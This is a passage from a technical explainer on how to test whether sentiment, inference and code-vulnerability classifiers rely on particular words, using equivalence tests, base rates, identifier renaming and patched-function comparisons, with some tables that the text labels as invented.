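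### The zero result for sentiment

The same method found no reliance on sentiment words. It selected ten word lists each for SST2 and IMDB, such as "superb, excellent, wonderful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five lists for SST2 and eight for IMDB occurred often enough to test on BERT. None passed, and the average drops were only 0.3 percentage points for SST2 and 0.7 for IMDB.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because these words express what the classifier should detect. They also write that the models have learned to ignore these associations, but the experiment doesn't show that. An edit has to remove "superb" from a positive review and still leave the review positive. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid near-synonyms, but a review can't stay positive without something positive in it. If "a superb film" becomes "a film I would happily watch again", a classifier that relies heavily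 on "superb" could still give the same output, because the new phrase is also evidence that the review is positive.

Some of the inference edits have this problem too. In a published example about temples in Nepal, the edit replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program counted the negation as removed. The 7.9 points therefore measure the effect of the listed words, and the effect of negation in general may be larger.

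The zero result supports only the narrower claim that BERT doesn't need these particular words if the text expresses the same sentiment in another way. Deleting "superb" without replacing it, and inserting it into a plain plot summary, would test whether BERT uses the word at all. If the output changes in those tests but not after an edit that preserves the sentiment, the classifier uses the word as one of several signs of a positive review. The evidence for the zero result is also weaker than for MultiNLI, because it comes from one training run of one model and no human audited the sentiment edits.

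Similarly, suppose the developers replace `memcpy` with a hand-written loop that copies the same bytes, so any flaw remains. If the prediction stays the same, the classifier may well recognise copying in both forms, which is what they want. The unchanged prediction doesn't show that `memcpy` had no influence on the original one.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A test that finds no significant effect may have had too few examples. The MultiNLI pattern with the odds ratio of 10 lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that passed. It failed because it had only 27 examples, which gave a p-value of 0.11. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −17 to +2 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice the measured average.

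The power of a test is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate a power of 0.34 for an effect of the observed size. That figure corresponds to a 5% significance level, but their procedure uses the 1% level, where the power is only about 0.15. Reaching a power of 0.80 would take almost 120 examples. They still think the result is consistent with the models not using the pattern.

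That seems unlikely given their other results. Every example with this pattern has "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis, and all three are on the list of negations that both models responded to. Unless the edits removed the pattern by changing only the premise, one would expect some effect. It seems most reasonable to treat the test of this pattern as inconclusive.

To show that an effect is negligible, developers need an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, they choose a margin δ, the smallest effect that would matter. They then test two null hypotheses, that the true effect is at least δ and that it is at most −δ. If they can reject both at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter by their own standard. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. (It is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.)

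In this invented table, the margin is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.20 throughout. The effect is the drop in probability after renaming the word, minus the drop after renaming a control word.

| Word | Functions | Average effect | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `proj_log` | 100 | 0.080 | 0.047 to 0.113 | Large enough to matter |
| `tmp` | 100 | 0.005 | −0.028 to 0.038 | Undecided |
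| `tmp` | 400 | 0.005 | −0.011 to 0.021 | Too small to matter |
| `size` | 1,600 | 0.012 | 0.004 to 0.020 | Real, but too small to matter |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant effect for `tmp` with either number of functions, but only the larger sample is enough to rule out reliance on it. The same test would find a significant effect for `size`, although that effect is well below the margin.

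The margin should depend on the consequences of an error. If 2% of functions have a probability within 0.03 of the cut-off for "vulnerable", shifting probabilities by up to 0.03 can change at most 2% of the predictions. The developers can then decide whether that is acceptable. They should also look at the changes for individual functions, because increases and decreases can cancel out in the average.

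Ravuru and Srivastava describe RoBERTa as immune to the three patterns that passed only for BERT. The smallest effect they counted was 3 points, which could also serve as the margin for immunity. If RoBERTa's changes varied about as much as BERT's, the 90% intervals would extend at least 3.3 points on either side of the average, too wide to establish immunity even if the average change were zero.

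Equivalence tests need many examples. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a true effect of zero, the developers need about 380 functions for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.03. Only 100 functions contain `proj_log`, so if renaming it had made no difference, they could have expected to rule out only effects above about 0.06.

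## Keywords and names in code classifiers

The developers could rename `proj_log` without changing what the program does, because programmers choose the names of their own variables and functions. Names of variables and functions are called identifiers. Keywords such as `if` and `return` belong to the language, and its grammar determines where they can appear. `memcpy` is also an identifier, but it comes from the standard library, so C programmers know what it does without seeing its code. It is part of the library's API, the set of functions the library offers to other programs.

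| Word | How a programmer could change it | What a high attribution might reflect |
|---|---|---|
| `return`, `if` | Only by rewriting the order of execution | How common the word is, the size of the function, or other words on the same line |
| `tmp`, `size` | Rename it within the function | A programmer's habits, or a hint about the variable's purpose |
| `proj_log` | Rename it throughout the project | The project, or what the called function does |
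| `memcpy` | Call it through a wrapper, or write different code | A dangerous operation, or the kind of code that copies memory |

### How common a word is to begin with

Studies of vulnerability detectors often add up the token scores on each line and examine the ten highest-scoring lines. A common keyword will appear on many of these lines even if the ranking is random. To correct for this, one can compare how often the word appears on highlighted lines with its base rate, which is how often it appears in the code as a whole:

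enrichment = (occurrences per highlighted line) / (occurrences per line of code)

A random ranking gives an enrichment of about 1. Suppose the 2,000 functions in the invented test set have 30 lines each, and the developers highlight ten lines per function. A third of the lines containing any given word would then be highlighted by chance.

| Word | Lines with the word | Expected among highlighted lines | Found there | Enrichment |
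|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 4,800 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1.13 |
| `memcpy` | 600 | 200 | 360 | 1.80 |
| `proj_log` | 400 | 133 | 300 | 2.25 |

`return` appears on five times as many highlighted lines as `memcpy`, but on only 13% more than expected by chance. This excess of 200 lines would still be statistically significant, at about six standard errors if the lines are independent.

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, did compare highlighted words with their base rates. They explained the predictions of seven detectors, read a sample of the highlighted lines by hand, and then counted the words that seemed to come up often. The middle columns of this table give occurrences per 100 lines, with the highlighted lines averaged over the seven detectors:

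| Word | All code | Highlighted lines | Reported enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `error` | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.79 |
| `print` | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.78 |
| `alloc` | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.52 |
| `for` | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.47 |
| `memset` | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.39 |
| `memcpy` | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.21 |
| `while` | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| `if` | 10.8 | 11.9 | 1.10 |

`if` has by far the highest raw count but the lowest enrichment, while the words for error messages have the highest enrichment. The figure for `memcpy` is not very reliable because most of the excess comes from three detectors. Its rate on highlighted lines was at the base rate for three others and below it for one. The table has no entry for `return`.

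Even the 2.79 for `error` doesn't show that the detectors react to that word. A line's score is the sum of its token scores, so if most token scores are positive, longer lines tend to score higher. Calls that print an error message are usually long because they contain a function name, several arguments and a sentence of English. Comparing these lines with others of the same length would show how much of the enrichment is not due to length, but the study doesn't do this.

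One of its examples closely resembles the `proj_log` problem. LineVul, a detector based on a BERT-like model, flagged a safe function from the video software FFmpeg as vulnerable. The second and third highest-scoring lines were calls to `av_log`, FFmpeg's own logging function, with messages about invalid image files. LineVul may have learned to associate `av_log` with vulnerable code. It could also have reacted to the word "error", to the sort of function that reads untrusted files, or to something else on these long lines. Nobody renamed `av_log` to test whether the name mattered.

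### When detectors highlight the same lines

Steenhoek and colleagues also measured how many of the top ten lines each pair of detectors shared. The average ranged from 3.38 lines for Devign and PLBART to 6.88 for LineVul and ReGVD. They find this overlap interesting because the detectors' predictions agreed much less, with all nine detectors giving the same answer for only 7% of the test functions.

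Two random selections of ten lines also overlap, by an average of 100/*n* lines in a function of *n* lines. The average is 3.3 lines for a function of 30 lines and 6.7 for one of 15, which covers almost the whole range that the study reports. An overlap of three or four lines is therefore no evidence of agreement unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. The differences between pairs of models are more informative, since all pairs were compared on the same functions. LineVul and ReGVD shared twice as many lines as Devign and PLBART, which chance can't explain, although LineVul and ReGVD could both favour long lines.

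Even if the detectors agreed on which lines mattered, that wouldn't show they had found the flaw. LineVul correctly flagged an FFmpeg function that never releases some of the memory it reserves, but the line that reserves this memory was not among its ten top-ranked lines. Some detectors cut off long functions at a fixed number of tokens, and in some cases they gave the right answer even though the flaw was in the part they cut, so they must have relied on something else.

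Retraining also changed many individual predictions. With three random seeds, an average of 34.9% of test functions did not get the same prediction each time, although overall scores stayed similar. A retrained model may therefore not make the prediction that a highlighted word was supposed to explain.

### A count without a base rate

Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection*, trained five detectors on MegaVul, a dataset of 14,216 vulnerable and 377,185 other functions. They took the ten highest-scoring lines from each vulnerable function that a detector had classified correctly, and counted how often each of 15 statement types appeared in them. Field expressions, which read or write part of a data structure (as in `s->size`), and function calls together made up more than half of the total. Loops and `switch` statements were rare.

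The team did not compare these counts with the rest of the code, so the counts don't support its conclusion that calls and field expressions are especially risky, or its suggestion that loops got little attention because they are usually simple. C code is full of calls and field expressions, so they would also dominate ten random lines. If they made up 55% of all statements, a 55% share of the highlighted lines would mean that the detectors had no preference for them.

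A low raw count can wrongly suggest that detectors give a word little weight. Steenhoek and colleagues found `for` in fewer than 4 in 100 highlighted lines, but it was still about one and a half times as common there as in the code as a whole. They used different data and partly different detectors from Ni and colleagues, so this ratio may not apply to Ni and colleagues' detectors.

The count covers only vulnerable functions. If the same statements dominate the highlighted lines of safe functions, they don't help explain why a detector labels a function vulnerable. The team also used attention scores for the two detectors that process code as text and other methods for the three that convert it into a graph, so differences between detectors could come from the scoring methods.

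### Testing detectors with new names

Renaming identifiers avoids the problem of base rates because the test measures a change in the classifier's output. It also avoids a difficulty with prose, where replacing a word usually changes the meaning at least slightly. Some names are unsafe to change, however, because the program uses them to look up functions while it runs or because they belong to code outside the project. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) therefore rename only identifiers defined in the code being tested, exclude names that affect how the program finds other code, and check that the syntax tree is otherwise identical.

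The next table compares three renaming experiments. Ni and colleagues tested their detectors on MegaVul. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, used SARD, a collection of partly synthetic programs with marked flaws. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* trained a logistic regression on token counts from Devign, a dataset of functions from FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two.

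| Detector and data | Names replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LineVul, MegaVul | Parameters and local variables | F1 from 0.195 to 0.183 |
| SVulD, MegaVul | Parameters and local variables | F1 from 0.172 to 0.186 |
| IVDetect, MegaVul | Parameters and local variables | F1 from 0.141 to 0.025 |
| LineVul, SARD | Identifiers | Precision down 68 points, recall down 0.4 |
| SySeVR, SARD | Identifiers | Precision down 7 points, recall down 10 |
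| Single-token counts, Devign | Every name not on a keyword list | Precision-recall area from 0.634 to 0.525 |

New names barely affected LineVul on MegaVul, where inserting irrelevant comments lowered its F1 almost as much (to 0.186), but on SARD its precision collapsed. The two tests differ in their data and measures, and Ni and colleagues didn't rename called functions, so their test wouldn't have changed `proj_log`. Still, LineVul's sensitivity to names depends on what its training data offer, so neither result should be generalized.

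On SARD, LineVul's recall hardly changed, so the renaming must have made it flag many safe functions. If its precision had fallen from 95% to 27%, for example, false alarms would have risen from about 5 to 270 per 100 correct alarms. LineVul seems to have used familiar names to recognise safe functions. Such names would have negative scores, so a developer who looked only for words that push towards "vulnerable" would miss them.

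IVDetect's F1 also fell to between 0.051 and 0.055 after edits that left all names alone, such as removing comments or adding a line that does nothing. Renaming lowered it to 0.025, so at most the additional drop is due to the names. For the Devign detector (which shares its name with the dataset), removing comments and renaming variables each lowered F1 from 0.122 to 0.075. Without the other edits as controls, one would have attributed the whole drop to the names.

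The token-count experiment needs a similar correction. One version of its classifier uses only five measurements: line count, token count, depth of nested braces, parameter count and estimated complexity. None of these should depend on names, but the renaming lowered this version's score too, from 0.638 to 0.550. The renaming, which used simple text patterns instead of a parser, probably changed something besides names. The classifier with single-token counts lost only about 0.02 more. The renaming also seems to have replaced `memcpy` along with project names, since `memcpy` isn't a C keyword. So even if it had changed only names, the test couldn't have distinguished a shortcut from a legitimate clue.

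### Removing the flaw and keeping the words

Whereas renaming changes the words and keeps the flaw, fixing the flaw and keeping the words tests whether a detector's output changes when the flaw is gone. In one SARD example, a program reserves 10 bytes and then uses `memcpy` to copy in ten integers, which need more space. Reserving enough bytes for ten integers fixes the program and leaves the `memcpy` call in place.

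Das and colleagues call such properties vulnerability features, as opposed to spurious features such as variable names. They wrote rules for the ten most frequent types of flaw in SARD, and their software applied two kinds of edit. One keeps the flaw, for instance by making the memory even smaller, so the prediction should stay the same, while the other removes it, so the prediction should change. They checked the edits by hand in 363 of 6,525 files.

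Only about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw changed a prediction. Edits that removed the flaw should have changed the prediction, but about 84% of them didn't. This table gives the share of flaw-removing edits after which each detector correctly changed its answer. The last column is the unweighted average over all ten flaws.

| Detector | Memory too small | Dangerous write call | Memory freed twice | All ten flaws |
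|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 32% | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| ReVeal | 0% | 0% | 31% | 10% |
| DeepDFA | 0% | 2.5% | 17% | 11% |
| LineVul | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SySeVR | 0% | 18% | 92% | 30% |

LineVul's prediction did not change for any of the ten flaws. SySeVR's 92% for memory freed twice is less impressive because its prediction also changed for 36% of the edits that kept this flaw.

Das and colleagues count calls to dangerous write functions such as `memcpy` as vulnerability features, not spurious ones, so it is surprising that ReVeal and LineVul never changed their predictions after edits meant to remove such a call. Evidently, both detectors can predict "vulnerable" without it. The call could still have influenced them, because the team counted only changes of class, which would exclude a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80. The team also trained the detectors on SARD and doesn't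 report holding out the functions it edited, so memorised labels may explain part of the 84%.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Real projects provide such a pair whenever a programmer fixes a vulnerability. The versions before and after the patch share nearly all their words, including project-specific names, so a detector that relies on those names will give both versions about the same score.

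Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, used such pairs to test five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built two datasets, each half made up of the same vulnerable functions. The other half was 19,418 patched versions of those functions in the first dataset and 19,418 unrelated functions in the second. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and then tested it on both.

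The models trained on unrelated functions and without reasoning reached an F1 of 78% to 84% on test functions of the same kind, and wrongly flagged 22% to 30% of the functions that weren't vulnerable. But on the paired test set, they flagged 94% to 95% of the patched functions. The team calls this the semantic trap, in which models recognise code that resembles vulnerable code but not the vulnerability itself.

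Training on the pairs helped little. Without reasoning, accuracy was between 55.6% and 58.3%, and the reported rates imply that answering "vulnerable" every time would have scored about 57%. Training with reasoning on the unrelated functions reduced false alarms, but mainly because the models flagged less code overall. Llama 3.1, for example, flagged 97% of vulnerable and 94% of patched functions before this training, and 69% and 65% after it. The gap between the two rates grew only from about 3 to 5 percentage points.

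Some of these errors may come from wrong labels rather than from the models. The functions come from commits (recorded changes to a project) that repaired a vulnerability, and programmers often change harmless functions in the same commit. The evidence Huang and colleagues cite shows only that more than half of the labels in their source datasets are correct. If a function was never vulnerable, a model should classify both versions the same way. But wrong labels alone can't easily explain why the models flagged 94% of patched functions and less than a third of unrelated ones.

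The experiment doesn't show which words were responsible. In a further test, seven edits that don't change a program's behaviour lowered F1 by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models without reasoning, but only two of these edits change names, and the reported figures combine all seven. The models could also have learned something more sensible than project names, such as which kinds of function tend to need security patches. That would help developers decide where to look, even if they couldn't use it to determine whether a particular function is safe.

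### Functions from the same project

Programmers on the same project share function names, data types, error messages and a coding style. If a random split puts their functions in both the training and test data, many of the same words appear in both. To measure how well the detector works on new projects, developers therefore have to keep all functions from one project on the same side of the split. Splitting by commit, as Huang and colleagues did, keeps the two versions of a function together but can still put other functions from the same project on both sides.

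Steenhoek and colleagues compared detectors' performance on familiar and new projects using MSR, a dataset of 310 projects. In each of five rounds, they set aside whole projects totaling at least 10,000 functions to serve as the new projects, and split the remaining functions at random into training, validation and test sets. F1 was lower on the new projects by 0.11 on average and by up to 0.32.

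They suspect that style and naming conventions are partly responsible. The gap alone can't confirm this, because new projects can also contain different types of vulnerability. Surprisingly, training on more projects didn't help. Five of six detectors had a higher median score after training on 76,000 functions from Chrome than after training on as many from about 50 projects. However, the description of the test sets doesn't make clear whether they excluded Chrome. If they included it, the detectors trained on Chrome had an advantage.

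The token-count baseline shows how much word counts alone can achieve. Its main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common vulnerable functions are. A random ranking scores about the same as their share of the test data, so the two test sets have different starting points:

| Classifier | Random split (chance 0.456) | From FFmpeg to QEMU (chance 0.426) |
|---|---|---|
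| Five measurements, no tokens | 0.638 | 0.434 |
| Counts of single tokens | 0.634 | 0.423 |
| Measurements, single tokens and pairs | 0.642 | 0.436 |

With a random split, counting words is clearly better than guessing. Among the 10% of functions that the combined version ranks highest, about 73% are vulnerable, compared with 46% of all functions. But after training on FFmpeg, the word counts were no better than chance on QEMU, apparently because the links between words and vulnerabilities in FFmpeg did not carry over.

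The five measurements use no names and did almost as badly on QEMU, so unfamiliar names can't be the only reason the word counts did badly there. The relation between a function's size and its label must also differ between the two projects. On the random split, the measurements did as well as the word counts, so some words may get high scores only because they are more frequent in long or complicated functions.

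A higher F1 on this dataset is weak evidence of a better detector, because answering "vulnerable" for every function would score 0.63 on the random split. The word counts scored 0.61, while the deep detectors originally tuned on Devign scored about 0.52 to 0.59 in the reproductions by Steenhoek and colleagues. These scores are also hard to compare because the two studies used different splits.

### Why names can be good evidence

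A drop in performance after renaming shows that a classifier uses names, but not that it should ignore them. Shen and colleagues argue that names are "often useful rather than spurious by default". Good names help people find errors in code, and misleading names can give them a wrong first impression.

The argument is especially strong for vulnerability detectors, which often receive just one function at a time. If that function calls `free_buffer`, the input doesn't include the code of `free_buffer`, so the name is the best evidence of what happens to the memory. Renaming the function everywhere would leave the program and the correct label unchanged, but a human reviewer would lose this evidence too. A fair test should therefore check the classifier's output when the code itself contains the answer and the name is misleading.

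Shen and colleagues built an experiment called Face/Off to test this, using general code tasks instead of vulnerability detection. Models had to match code with descriptions, search for code, summarise it and complete it. The experiment changes the names in steps and leaves the structure of the code alone:

1. The original names stay in place.
2. Similar names replace them, which keeps most of the information.
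3. Placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` remove most of it.
4. Names from an unrelated piece of code suggest the wrong purpose.

The last step shows more than an ordinary renaming test, because the models' answers often moved towards the meaning that the misleading names suggested. If unfamiliar names had merely confused the models, their errors would have pointed in many directions, so the models evidently relied on the names' meanings. Performance generally fell as names lost information or became misleading, and neither changes to the prompt nor additional training removed the pattern.

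In a separate test, the models had to infer a variable's type from code that made the type clear without the variable's name. Names mattered less in this test, so the models did use some other evidence. The large models in the study include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Much stronger models have since replaced them and may weigh names differently.

### What this means for `memcpy`, `proj_log` and `return`

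The developers of the invented classifier should test whether it checks the length that `memcpy` copies. They can take vulnerable functions whose only flaw is this length, correct it, and leave the call in place. If the predicted probability of a vulnerability falls sharply, the classifier uses `memcpy` together with the rest of the code. If it doesn't, the classifier may treat the call itself as proof of a vulnerability, which they can check by adding a correct `memcpy` call to safe functions and seeing whether the probability rises. The results on SARD suggest that many detectors would fail the first test, but those detectors may not depend on `memcpy` either.

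Calling `memcpy` through a wrapper with a meaningless name would be a less useful test. The wrapper would hide the dangerous operation from the classifier, so a lower probability would be reasonable.

Renaming `proj_log` to `fn_a` showed the developers that the classifier relies on the name. To find out what the classifier has learned about it, they can replace `proj_log` with a logging name from a project whose functions are mostly safe. If this lowers the probability more than `fn_a` did, the classifier has probably learned to associate logging names with particular projects.

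Another check is to run the classifier on patched functions that still call `proj_log`. If it flags most of these but few other safe functions from the same project, the name is a plausible reason.

A high score for `return` means little until the developers have compared it with the token's base rate and with its scores in functions of similar length. They should also look at the other words on the highlighted lines. In the FFmpeg function that never released its memory, two of LineVul's top ten lines were `return` statements that returned an error code. Those lines may have scored high because of the error codes rather than `return`.

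Still, a keyword can be part of a shortcut. Das and colleagues inserted `if(0==1) return;` at the start of each function, which has no effect because 0 never equals 1. DeepWukong's recall fell by 29 points and ReVeal's by 21. An empty `printf` statement in the same place lowered DeepWukong's recall by less than 1 point, so an extra line alone doesn't explain its drop. In the training data, 326 SARD files repair a vulnerability by adding a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`, and DeepWukong had apparently learned to treat such conditions as a sign of a repair. Neither `if` nor `return` is suspicious on its own, so a list of high-scoring words would probably not have revealed this shortcut.
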